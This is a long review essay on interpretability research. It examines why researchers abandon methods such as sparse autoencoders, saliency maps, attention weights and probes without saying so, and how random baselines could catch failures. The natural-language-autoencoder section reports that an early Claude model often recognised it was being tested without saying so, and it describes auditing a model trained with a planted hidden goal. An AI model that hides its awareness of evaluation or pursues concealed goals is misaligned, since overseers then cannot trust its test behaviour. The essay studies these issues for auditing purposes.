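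The newest tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained the two together to reduce the error

‖h − R(z)‖²

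where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The description takes the place of an SAE's list of active latents. This removes several of the assumptions behind SAEs, because a sentence can describe things that no single direction represents and there is no fixed dictionary to recover. The method still reads one layer at a time, and the choice of layer matters. In the planted-goal test, descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, while those from two thirds of the way through did not.

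The method instead assumes that the model can put the contents of its activations into words and that the verbaliser reports them accurately. The training objective rewards neither accuracy nor readability. In early runs, the descriptions sometimes became garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking as it read a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

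A bigger problem is that the descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read, such as a mention of a specific Korean chronicle when the text only concerned Korean history. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several positions. During training, the reconstructions went from capturing 30–40% of the variation in the activations to capturing 60–80%, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. This is further evidence that lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a better explanation. Besides measuring reconstruction error, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions revealed facts known to be in the activations. Scores on these tests improved, though in one case only from 83% to 86%.

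The method has produced leads that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, which led researchers to training examples where the prompt had been translated but not the answer. The descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognises tests without saying so. They indicated this awareness in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it.

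In the planted-goal test, agents with this tool found the goal without access to the training data, where SAEs had not helped. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the planted goal, so it had also learned about the invented Oxford study. When it named the study, it may have read this from the activation or recalled it from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the verbaliser could infer things the activation does not contain, and interpret the result as drawing out the model's latent knowledge. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants to discover the goal, but it matters a great deal to anyone who treats the description as a record of what the model was thinking at that moment.

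Compute also limits the method. Each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens, so covering every position becomes impractical in transcripts longer than roughly ten thousand tokens. Probes and SAEs need much less compute on long transcripts.

Anthropic also introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026, which lists words that a model seems ready to use but has not written. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains that the lens multiplies an activation by a Jacobian, a matrix of gradients, and then applies the model's last steps for turning activations into words. The lens therefore treats the effect of the later layers as approximately linear, much as the first saliency maps treated a whole classifier. In a commentary that Anthropic published, Nanda repeated some of the experiments on an openly available model.

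These new methods are not an unstated retreat from SAEs at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public summary, says that SAEs and attribution graphs have taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves", because experts still have to interpret them. Someone who believed every assumption behind SAEs could make that complaint, since it is about convenience. The technical paper adds a more substantive criticism, that SAEs can have unpredictable gaps in what they cover, but it also uses SAE features to check its own descriptions. Anthropic has also continued to develop SAEs. Its May 2026 *Circuits Updates* reported work on predicting which features will steer a model, and the June *Circuits Updates* called SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduced a version that averages over turns of a conversation.

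## Why retreats often go unstated

Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and both sides of the attention dispute, publicly explained at least some of their changes of mind. Those explanations come from a small number of people, and some appeared only in footnotes or online posts. Many more researchers used the same methods, and most have probably never published anything about whether they still believe the methods' assumptions. They could be silent for several reasons, some of them innocent.

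### Tests without a verdict

Researchers can hardly announce that a test has refuted an assumption when other tests disagree. Chaszczewicz describes a three-stage pattern: a method shows promise, a test undermines it, and further tests contradict one another. As a result, nobody can say which variant of the method suits a given task or when the method works at all. Saliency maps and attention weights both followed this pattern. Chaszczewicz does not describe a later stage in which researchers reject the method.

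Retreats often go unstated partly because nobody knows the correct explanation of a network's output. Every test of an explanation method therefore has to assume something about what a correct explanation looks like, and the method's defenders can dispute that assumption, as Sundararajan and Taly did over the black pixels in pictures of digits.

Chaszczewicz's third case suggests that known answers would not be enough. It concerns graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them. GNNExplainer, a method introduced in 2019, looks for the small part of a graph that most influences a prediction. Its inventors tested it on random graphs in which they had planted patterns that determined the correct class, so they knew what a good explanation should find. Chaszczewicz still places this work in the same three-stage pattern. Success on artificial data may not carry over to real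 data, and a network might reach the right class without using the planted pattern.

Inconclusive tests explain why researchers hesitate better than they explain why researchers drop an assumption without saying so. If the tests settle nothing, researchers have as much reason to keep the assumption as to drop it. They can also announce a change without conclusive results. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind interpreted their results on harmful prompts in several ways and still said publicly that they were moving their effort elsewhere.

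### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Researchers can't easily retract an assumption they never stated. The assumption behind attention maps was often implicit, and Lin and Liu found similarly unstated assumptions in prominent mechanistic papers.

Even a written assumption can be so vague that researchers can drop it without retracting anything. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) writes that the field has no satisfactory definition of a feature, and suspects that this causes many of its conceptual problems. In a comment on the essay, Adam Shai pointed out that people who call features the fundamental unit of neural networks may mean representations in general or only the latents of an SAE. They may also assume, without saying so, that a representation counts only if the network uses it. Someone who stops believing this about SAE latents can keep repeating the same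 sentence and mean representations in general.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report similar trouble with the word "explanation". The attention dispute was partly about what the word meant. A researcher whose explanations turn out to be unfaithful can say, perhaps truthfully, that the aim was always plausibility.

The most innocent cause is probably that the assumption was never written down, which fits the attention case well. But researchers may not return to an assumption even when it is written down. Anthropic's later description of SAEs as practical tools left open the 2023 conjecture about an idealised set of features. Researchers can also acknowledge a retreat from an unwritten assumption, as Jain and Wallace did in a footnote.

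### What publication rewards

Authors and journals tend to be reluctant to publish negative results. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* uses a mathematical model to show how this reluctance can lead a community to accept a false claim. In one version, an experiment supports a false claim 5% of the time and fails to support a true one 40% of the time. When the community demands strong evidence, it is likely to accept a false claim unless negative results are at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published.

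Some arithmetic roughly explains that threshold. A positive result is 12 times as likely if the claim is true (60% against 5%), and a negative result is about 2.4 times as likely if it is false (95% against 40%), so one positive result counts for nearly as much as three negative ones. Testing a false claim 100 times gives about 5 positive results and 95 negative ones. If journals print every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones, readers see about 5 positive results and 10 negative ones, and should believe the claim if they take the record at face value. If journals print a fifth of the negative results, readers see about 19 of them and should reject the claim.

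The model assumes that scientists test the same claim repeatedly, but interpretability researchers more often run a few different tests on a method, each of a slightly different claim.

Beese, Altunbaş and colleagues (2023), in *Did AI get more negative recently?*, studied criticism in AI research directly. They labelled 1,550 papers by hand according to whether their titles and abstracts extended earlier work or mainly criticised it, then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to more than 41,000 papers on machine learning and language processing from about 35 years. Most papers were positive, and increasingly so, but the number of negative papers had also grown considerably in recent years, and negative papers received more citations. Citations don't measure success in getting jobs or conference acceptances, and the data exclude critical papers that were never published. Still,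 the field does not seem to ignore criticism. For example, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" and "Attention is not Explanation" became well known because they were critical.

Those rewards are for criticising a method, which is different from giving up one's own. A retreat usually takes a paragraph rather than a paper, and a paper that introduces a new method hardly needs that paragraph. Beese and colleagues describe another study, in which David Jurgens and colleagues found that authors in language processing increasingly cite earlier work as background and less often compare or contrast it with their own. An author who cites an old method as background does not have to say what was wrong with it.

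Researchers may also stay silent because they fear for their reputations, though evidence from other sciences suggests that those who admit errors do not suffer much. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, found that after a retraction, citations to each of the author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with similar papers. The loss disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves. Researchers who stay silent don't seem to lose much either. *Self-correction in science* found that retraction cut a paper's citations to less than half, but cites other work in which failure to replicate had a much weaker effect, if any. A researcher whose method fails a test, but whose papers don't need retracting, is in much the same position as one whose paper failed to replicate, so citations provide little pressure to admit the failure.

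Mechanistic interpretability has less excuse than most fields for leaving retreats unstated, since much of it grew up outside journals. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023, its researchers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. No editor blocked negative results there. DeepMind's team made its announcements through these informal channels.

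### A new name for the field

The word "mechanistic" entered the field partly as a way to move away from saliency maps. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, machine learning researchers around 2020 worked mostly on image classification, and interpretability researchers mostly studied saliency. At one of the main machine learning conferences that year, more than three times as many papers referred to the leading computer vision conference as to any conference on computational linguistics.

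Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in the series of essays that began with *Zoom In*. Olah explained the choice in two social media posts in 2024. Shortly before Olah left Google, a senior colleague who had been put off by saliency maps said that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted such sceptics to see that studying circuits was different and to give it a second look.

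The term soon spread beyond that purpose. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research that describes a network's internals
- any work from the community that grew up around Olah's essays and the movement to make AI safe
- all interpretability research, especially on language models

Under the third meaning, the label "mechanistic" describes the authors, not what they did. Activation patching replaces a model's internal activations to see what changes. Nanda's 2022 guide to the field classed the technique as mechanistic, but not the paper Nanda credited with it.

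The split mattered most when Olah's group and others turned from image models to language models in 2021. Language researchers had been examining neural networks since about 2016 and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. They already had probes, neuron studies and attention maps, and an extensive literature on the flaws of each. Some early probes had seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, which taught researchers who used probes to insist on proper baselines. But popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, and researchers in the older community complained that newcomers were reinventing their tools. In 2025, years after researchers had learned this lesson from probes, stronger baselines changed the verdict on SAEs.

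A split of this kind can leave a dropped assumption unstated even if everyone is candid. People who enter a field after a dispute never held the assumption, so they have nothing to retract. The people who did hold it may now be doing work that goes by another name, so a reader who sees only the new papers finds no statement that anyone dropped it.

One commenter on Sharkey's essay made a harsher charge, that the term was coined to distance Olah's research from other approaches with known fundamental weaknesses, while mechanistic methods repeatedly failed in the same ways. Olah's own account confirms that distance was the aim, but it does not suggest concealment, because he was openly telling sceptics of saliency maps that they had a point. The claim that mechanistic methods failed in the same ways is stronger. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the mechanistic community has since returned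 to gradient-based attribution, and that many criticisms of probes, including the lack of causal evidence, also apply to SAEs. A new name made it easy to treat those criticisms as problems only for other researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the older community's perspective, though they credit the newer one with most of the field's popularity.

### Whose criticism counted

A published refutation puts pressure on a method's users only if they take the critics seriously. An *AxBench* co-author, whose benchmark found that SAEs lost to simpler methods, argues that most negative evaluations of SAEs had little influence. In this account, the field treated interpretability and SAEs as nearly the same thing from May 2024 to March 2025, although SAEs had no record of successes to justify this. Opinion changed only when influential people within the SAE movement began to criticise the method,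 and then it changed far too abruptly. The co-author had warned in August 2024 that the convergence on SAEs seemed premature.

Someone whose own negative results had been ignored would be likely to see events this way. But Sharkey, who helped introduce SAEs, gives a similar date for the turn. Sharkey's essay describes a sense of crisis that set in especially after the DeepMind team's harmful-intent results, which it calls the straw that broke the camel's back.

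The image of a last straw also suggests that earlier criticism had been accumulating. DeepMind's researchers said that other groups' negative results had helped persuade them, so outside criticism carried some weight, at least with insiders. Believers in SAEs also had a respectable reason to wait for the insiders, because they could suspect that an outsider who reported poor results had trained or used the SAEs badly. That is much harder to suspect of people who designed some of the best ones.

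If a researcher's standing matters this much, that would help explain why ordinary users say nothing. A doctoral student who stops using SAEs has little reason to think anyone would care to read about it, and may not want to contradict a leading laboratory. Once the leaders have spoken, another announcement seems unnecessary. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the impressions of two participants, neither of whom asked users why they had kept quiet.

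### How theories fade in other sciences

Meehl (1978) described a similar problem in psychology. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, he complained that theories in areas such as social and clinical psychology were neither refuted nor built upon. He compared them to the old generals in the saying, "They never die, they just slowly fade away." In his account, researchers were enthusiastic about a theory at first and tried to apply it widely. They were disappointed when negative data arrived, and grew more baffled as results proved inconsistent. They then made a series of ad hoc excuses for the theory, and eventually lost interest and did something else.

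Meehl's first example was "level of aspiration", a concept about what people expect of themselves. When Meehl was a student around 1940, it appeared in nearly every psychological journal and was supposed to explain everything from mental illness to politics. By the 1970s, some general textbooks did not mention it and others gave it a couple of sentences. Nobody had shown that the concept had no merit, and Meehl thought it probably had some. The other example was "risky shift", the idea that groups take greater risks than individuals. A reviewer of 196 papers from the 1960s concluded that they cast doubt on the effect they were meant to explain, and that the original question was still open after ten years. Meehl (1990) repeated the diagnosis twelve years later.

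Meehl blamed the difficulty of the subject, for which the 1978 paper lists twenty reasons, and the way psychologists tested their theories. Psychologists usually predicted only that two groups would differ. Two groups nearly always differ a little, so whether a study detected the difference depended largely on its sample size and showed little about the theory. Meehl wanted theories to predict particular values, or at least ranges or the shape of a curve, so that they could clearly fail.

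This criticism applies to much of interpretability. Nobody stated in advance how much reconstruction error would count against the assumptions behind SAEs, or what share of a network's neurons would need to have several meanings to show that neurons were the wrong unit. The excuse that the subject is hard to study applies much less. People differ from one another, remember earlier experiments and react to being studied, whereas an experimenter can rerun a network on the same input, change one activation and record every effect. Theories of neural networks therefore have less reason to fade away than theories of personality.

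Scientists seldom say in print that a particular paper is wrong. *Statistical modelling of citation exchange between statistics journals* notes that, according to most available studies, relatively few papers receive negative citations. The best-known study of the subject, by Catalini and colleagues in 2015, found that papers with negative citations tend to be cited less over time, as Beese and colleagues report. They also cite a comparison across fields by Lamers and colleagues, which found that disagreement was most common in the social sciences and humanities and least common in mathematics and computer science. Interpretability researchers may therefore have picked up some of their reticence from computer science. But Meehl's examples come from fields where disagreement is more common, so open disagreement does not by itself bring a theory to a clear end.

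### Whether the field is unusually silent

The *AxBench* co-author who thinks the field ignored its critics also thinks that interpretability researchers agonise over their methods, beliefs and minor setbacks more than researchers in any other field of AI. The co-author compares them with researchers in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. When reports emerged that supposed breakthroughs there came from contaminated data, researchers carried on without declaring a crisis. This is one person's impression, but it fits the number of retreats that interpretability researchers have put on record.

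Sharkey's essay uses Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers work within a shared framework until unsolved anomalies accumulate and they begin to question its foundations. Sharkey describes a first wave of mechanistic interpretability, which polysemantic neurons ended, and a second wave, built on dictionary learning, which is now in crisis. The essay lists seven anomalies, including feature splitting and absorption, and concludes that methods probably should not aim for sparsity. By the definitions used here, this is a stated retreat by someone who helped start the second wave.

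Sharkey's proposed replacement, parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, and each input should require as few of them as possible. Sharkey had an interest in declaring a crisis because the new method came from Sharkey's own team, but the essay presents it as an early, unproven idea. People with a replacement to offer may be the most likely to state a retreat, because doing so gives readers a reason to want the new method.

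There is also a principled defence of dropping assumptions without saying so. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), Olah and Jermyn argued that interpretability is too young to have fixed standards, and that even the idea of a feature is open to debate. A physicist of the 1800s who listed every explanation he could think of for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, and a researcher who tests two hypotheses about neural networks may likewise have missed the right one. They therefore want room to explore, and they distrust early metrics because even a careful measurement can fail to track the property that matters. They propose the "signal of structure" as a guide, meaning a pattern so intricate that it cannot come from noise or from the instrument, like the first drawings of cells under a microscope. They warn that saliency maps can fail this standard, because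 much of their structure comes from the input image.

If every assumption is provisional, dropping one is an ordinary part of the work, and a formal retraction would overstate its importance. This is a fair defence of a researcher who tries an idea for a month, but it is less convincing when hundreds of people have built on the assumption. Researchers can also be candid about mistakes while they are still exploring. Olah and Jermyn, for example, took one sentence to record that summary statistics had misled their own team about a change to dictionary learning, a mistake revealed by looking at the features.

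The *AxBench* co-author sympathises with this position but argues that, without benchmarks, well-known groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to justify every assumption. Sharkey rejects the premise, arguing that the field has always had a framework because it inherited its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience. Neuroscientists described neurons with mixed responses perhaps as early as 1998, long before researchers studying artificial networks worried about polysemantic neurons.

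Some researchers probably leave a retreat unstated only because they moved to other work. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe researchers moving to language models after the success of GPT-3, charities giving millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and established researchers adopting that label as students and funders came to favour it. Someone who changed topics for funding or to work on language models may have no view on whether saliency maps work.

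### Counts that could separate the causes

These explanations predict different patterns in the literature. To look for these patterns, someone would have to follow a group of researchers who used a method before its main refutation through several years of later publications, posts and talks. For each one, a coder would record which methods the researchers used, whether they mentioned the refutation, and what reason they gave for any change.

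| Main cause of silence | What the counts should show |
|---|---|
| Tests without a verdict | Use declines slowly, with no sharp drop after any one critical paper |
| Unwritten assumptions | Researchers who had stated the assumption explain their change more often than those who had not |
| Publication rewards | Explanations appear in posts and talks but rarely in papers |
| Split communities | Early users keep the method, and newcomers never take it up |
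| Standing | Use drops after insiders speak, not after earlier criticism by outsiders |
| Change of work | Researchers return to the method when they return to the old kind of model |

Several of these could be true at once, in which case the counts would show which matters most for each method. The last row is especially useful because it separates people who lost confidence in a method from people who no longer needed it.

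No one appears to have made such a count, and the existing counts measure other things. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched databases for the names of fields and found 23 publications for "mechanistic interpretability" in the Web of Science for 2024, up from 3 in 2022. The search for "explainable artificial intelligence" found 1,963. They warn that such searches miss blogs, forums and relevant papers that do not use the term, and pick up unrelated work on mechanisms in fields such as medicine. Even an accurate count of this kind would show how popular a label is, not which methods researchers stopped using or why.

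Beese and colleagues' classifier comes closer, since it shows that a program can classify papers on a large scale by their stance toward earlier work. But it uses only titles and abstracts, and it would probably score a paper that introduces a successful new method as positive. *Towards Monosemanticity* is such a paper, yet it contains one of the field's clearest retreats. To count retreats, people, or a language model whose work people had checked, would have to read the full texts, footnotes and posts.

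## What unstated retreats cost researchers, and ways to record them

Nobody has counted unstated retreats, so their total harm to researchers is unknown, but three kinds of harm seem likely. Researchers may have to rediscover a test that others already knew, newcomers may build on a method that its experienced users have abandoned, and an idea that people dropped without a strong test may be hard to revive. Rediscovery is the easiest to check, because papers cite the earlier work that their authors knew about.

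### The random-network check after 2018

A method that explains what a network has learned should find much less in an untrained network. The 2018 saliency tests applied this idea to image classifiers. The same year, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman applied it to language and found that a probe could identify parts of speech from an untrained network's activations almost as accurately as from a trained network's.

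Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built on that result with a different control. They left the language model ELMo as it was and randomised the labels. Every word in the vocabulary got one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They called this a control task and defined

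selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of only 4.5. The second probe's high accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn almost any labelling. On a task about which words depend on which, the same kind of probe did slightly better on the random rule than on real grammar.

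Hewitt and Liang also showed that a random-network check can mislead when used alone. A linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Those scores alone would imply that the ELMo layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the ELMo layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising individual words in the untrained network.

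Researchers who use probes also argued over this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects that control tasks are unlike language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but gets only one label in a control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether random labels prevent a representation from helping the probe. Control tasks remain in use, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

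### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs on a trained one-layer model and a random network, and automated interpretability scores clearly separated the two. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on several versions with random weights. As a control, they gave a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so there was nothing consistent for the SAEs to find.

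A language model then described each latent, and a language model used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text activated the latent. The control scored near chance. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones.

The descriptions were correct, but latents from random networks were easy to describe because they mostly responded to one token or a few. In trained networks, the latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but this did not raise their scores. Heap and colleagues concluded that the metric is insufficient, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They cite earlier work on chess models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language may differ because most words and concepts are rare, and a random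 network can preserve that sparseness.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but randomised part of the SAE. One baseline froze the dictionary directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder. A third let the directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting values was at least 0.8. In the headline comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

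The near-ties came mainly from the third baseline, whose directions are less random than they sound. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction at the 0.8 limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point. Some of that baseline's success may therefore come from real learning. The fully frozen versions were clearly worse at reconstruction, explaining about 60% of the variance where the trained SAE explained 85%. Still, a metric that barely distinguishes the baselines from ordinary SAEs cannot show that training found the right directions.

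### Causal tests on random networks

Interventions were supposed to avoid the weaknesses of probes. One approach, causal abstraction, starts with an algorithm that the network might be using. Suppose a text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends "Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to pick Juana. Researchers look for the part of the activation that stores the order, replace it with the same part from a text with the other order, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

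Experimenters can swap parts of an activation other than sets of neurons. They translate the activation into new coordinates, make the swap there and translate back. Most studies use a linear translation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed non-linear translations and reached 100% accuracy on this task with randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task.

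They also proved that, with no limit on the translation, any algorithm can match any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main condition is that different inputs produce different activations. Each activation then contains all the information in its input, so a powerful enough translation can work out any variable from it. The proof does not show that such a translation can be learned from limited data, but the experiments show that it sometimes can. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, so the restricted version of the method does better on this check.

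Sutter and colleagues recognised the problem. They say their result revives the argument over how complex a probe may be, which the probing literature never settled. They also note that one earlier study had already applied control tasks to causal abstraction.

### Dead salmon and missing citations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names many of these results after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. In the paper's parallel example, a probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance.

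The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on several randomised networks and count how often the result is as strong as the trained network's. With B randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are enough to get below 0.05. The paper calls even this test a low bar, since several incompatible explanations can all pass it.

The table shows which earlier tests each work cites.

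| Work | What was random | Earlier tests it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Liang | Labels, and the network in one comparison | Zhang and Bowman, but not the saliency tests |
| Heap and colleagues | The language model | The saliency tests, but neither probing paper |
| Sutter and colleagues | The language model | Hewitt and Liang |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | The language model | The saliency tests, Heap and Sutter, but not Hewitt and Liang |
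| Korznikov and colleagues | Part of the SAE | Heap, but neither the saliency tests nor Hewitt and Liang |

All of these groups had earlier work to draw on, and the check was never forgotten. The connection is weakest between SAE research and probing research. Zhang and Bowman reported in 2018 that word identity is especially easy to read from an untrained network. Anyone who knew this could have guessed that SAEs on random networks would find single-word latents, and that these would do well on a score based on describing latents.

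Unstated retreats explain little of this delay, since the researchers who used probes had published the problem and argued about it for years. The divide between research communities explains more, though it may be narrowing. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a study of directions linked to a model's refusals, says that probing research had already answered a version of its question and credits that work with "a discipline this subfield lacks". In saliency research, the 2018 test remains routine. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs it but notes the later objections, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, treats it as necessary but not sufficient.

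### Building on a method that others have left

A newcomer usually learns a method from its papers, tutorials and software, which stay the same when experienced users lose interest. For example, a newcomer who relied on DeepMind's papers could have spent months improving SAE reconstruction after the team had turned to other work.

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners on how they had chosen an explanation method. About 53% named ease of implementation or good documentation, 47% popularity, and only 29% rigorous research behind the method (respondents could give several reasons). Almost a quarter had either not checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were. People who choose this way will not notice an unstated retreat, because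 a method stays documented and popular for years after its early users stop using it. But the sample is small, and respondents were not asked whether they had known of evidence against their method.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model labelled 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. About 18% dealt with feature attribution or saliency maps. That is a large share five years after the randomisation tests, but it does not show that the newcomers were misled, because some of these papers may repair or criticise the old methods.

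Contradictory results can also both remain in the literature. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two mechanistic explanations of the same model, published in 2023 and 2024, that appear valid separately but cannot both be true. Unless somebody withdraws one, a student may build on whichever they find first.

### Reviving an idea that nobody tested properly

When researchers gradually abandon an idea without a clear test, anyone who later wants to revive it must first work out what went wrong. If a test had ruled the idea out, they would know which result to overturn. The best example is neurons, whose value for tracing circuits became clear only in 2025. This is only one case, and researchers did return to the idea, so the harm was a delay.

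SAEs could be the next method that researchers abandon. Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance, and the TopK design recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. This is a promising lead, but researchers won't follow it up if they have concluded that "SAEs don't work". DeepMind's team reduced this risk by saying what could make it return to SAEs.

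### The case for moving on quickly

Long disputes also take up researchers' time. Researchers argued over the randomisation tests for four years without arriving at a general ranking of saliency methods, so someone who left in 2019 to study circuits missed very little. Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss a similar objection to their own position, that many existing methods may be so flawed that refining them is wasted effort, and it may be better to discard them and try something else. They reply that good foundations would provide clear goals and evaluations for future methods, and need not make the old ones usable.

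The argument for speed justifies leaving a dispute, but researchers can leave one and still say that they changed their minds. A researcher can write "we no longer think attention weights show what the model used, for the reasons given by Jain and Wallace" and never return to the subject. The sentence might attract a reply or annoy a co-author. Those drawbacks are minor if hundreds of people still use the method, but the sentence may not be worth the trouble if nobody else took up the idea.

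### Writing down what would count against an assumption

Recent proposals ask researchers to make claims that could be shown to be false. Barez and colleagues report several calls in 2025 and 2026 for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to include explicit limits, and expect people to teach those limits with the theory. Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation, so that readers can see how strong a claim an experiment supports.

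Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a good explanation should be hard to vary. They score an explanation E by

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

and call it hard to vary if no small edit improves the score. Take the latent for words starting with S that misses "short". Adding an exception for "short" improves the accuracy and also makes the explanation more complex. If the fit improves by more than the added complexity, the original explanation was easy to vary. This measure depends on how one counts complexity, which is itself disputed.

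Written conditions for dropping a claim would have helped most in research on attention. Choi and colleagues could have written in 2016 that they would stop calling a past visit "influential" if shuffling the attention weights left the prediction unchanged. Anyone could then have run the test that year.

In SAE research, the conjecture about an idealised set of features was published in 2023, but it was hard to refute because anyone could blame a failure on the dictionary being too small. A condition such as "the same latents should recur in two training runs" would have been much easier to test.

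Writing down the conditions a method depends on might have changed little for saliency maps, because a checklist cannot make people record an assumption they have not noticed. Simonyan and colleagues stated their linear approximation but not the idea that sensitivity equals importance, probably because that idea did not seem like an assumption.

### Baselines that were available from the start

In all four cases, much of the important evidence came from a simple comparison that researchers could have made years earlier. Edge detectors and random networks both existed in 2013. Researchers could have set all attention weights equal in 2014. They could have compared every dictionary with neurons, and logistic regression is far older than SAEs. Strong baselines would probably have changed more than any other remedy. The right baseline is easier to pick in hindsight, though, and the saliency dispute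 shows that people can disagree about what a baseline proves.

Running controls usually takes modest compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on a single GPU. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests controls that require no retraining, such as randomising one block of the network or rotating its activations.

Two papers from 2026 show this in practice. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* uses an SAE to detect that a model has been fine-tuned. The detector still worked when the experimenters replaced the trained dictionary with random directions. They kept the detector, but said that it was not evidence about trained SAE features and declined to call it an "SAE signature". *The Signs Were Always There* checked its method for finding readable dimensions in language models on random versions of three models, and the method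 did well. It found none of the 175 features tested in two of them and 11 in the third, and its open-ended search found only one feature, which was incoherent.

### Shared benchmarks and room to explore

A shared benchmark, such as *AxBench* for steering, makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison. But if the field had fixed a benchmark for SAEs in 2023, it might well have chosen reconstruction error and automated interpretability scores, which later proved unable to show that an SAE had found the right features. A benchmark needs its own random baseline before anyone relies on it. Artificial tasks with known answers are only a partial solution because, as with GNNExplainer, success on them may not carry over to real tasks.

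The broader objection, close to Olah and Jermyn's, is that fixed benchmarks discourage people from looking for things that nobody yet knows how to measure. Deep learning advanced through trial and error long before there was much theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in predictive accuracy, whereas explanation has none. Their answer addresses the comparison with deep learning, but it gives no reason to think that today's benchmarks measure the right thing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a sensible compromise by exempting exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Researchers would then have to say which of their results are exploratory. Most of the harm comes later, when other people cite an exploratory result as an established one.

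### Negative results and signed statements

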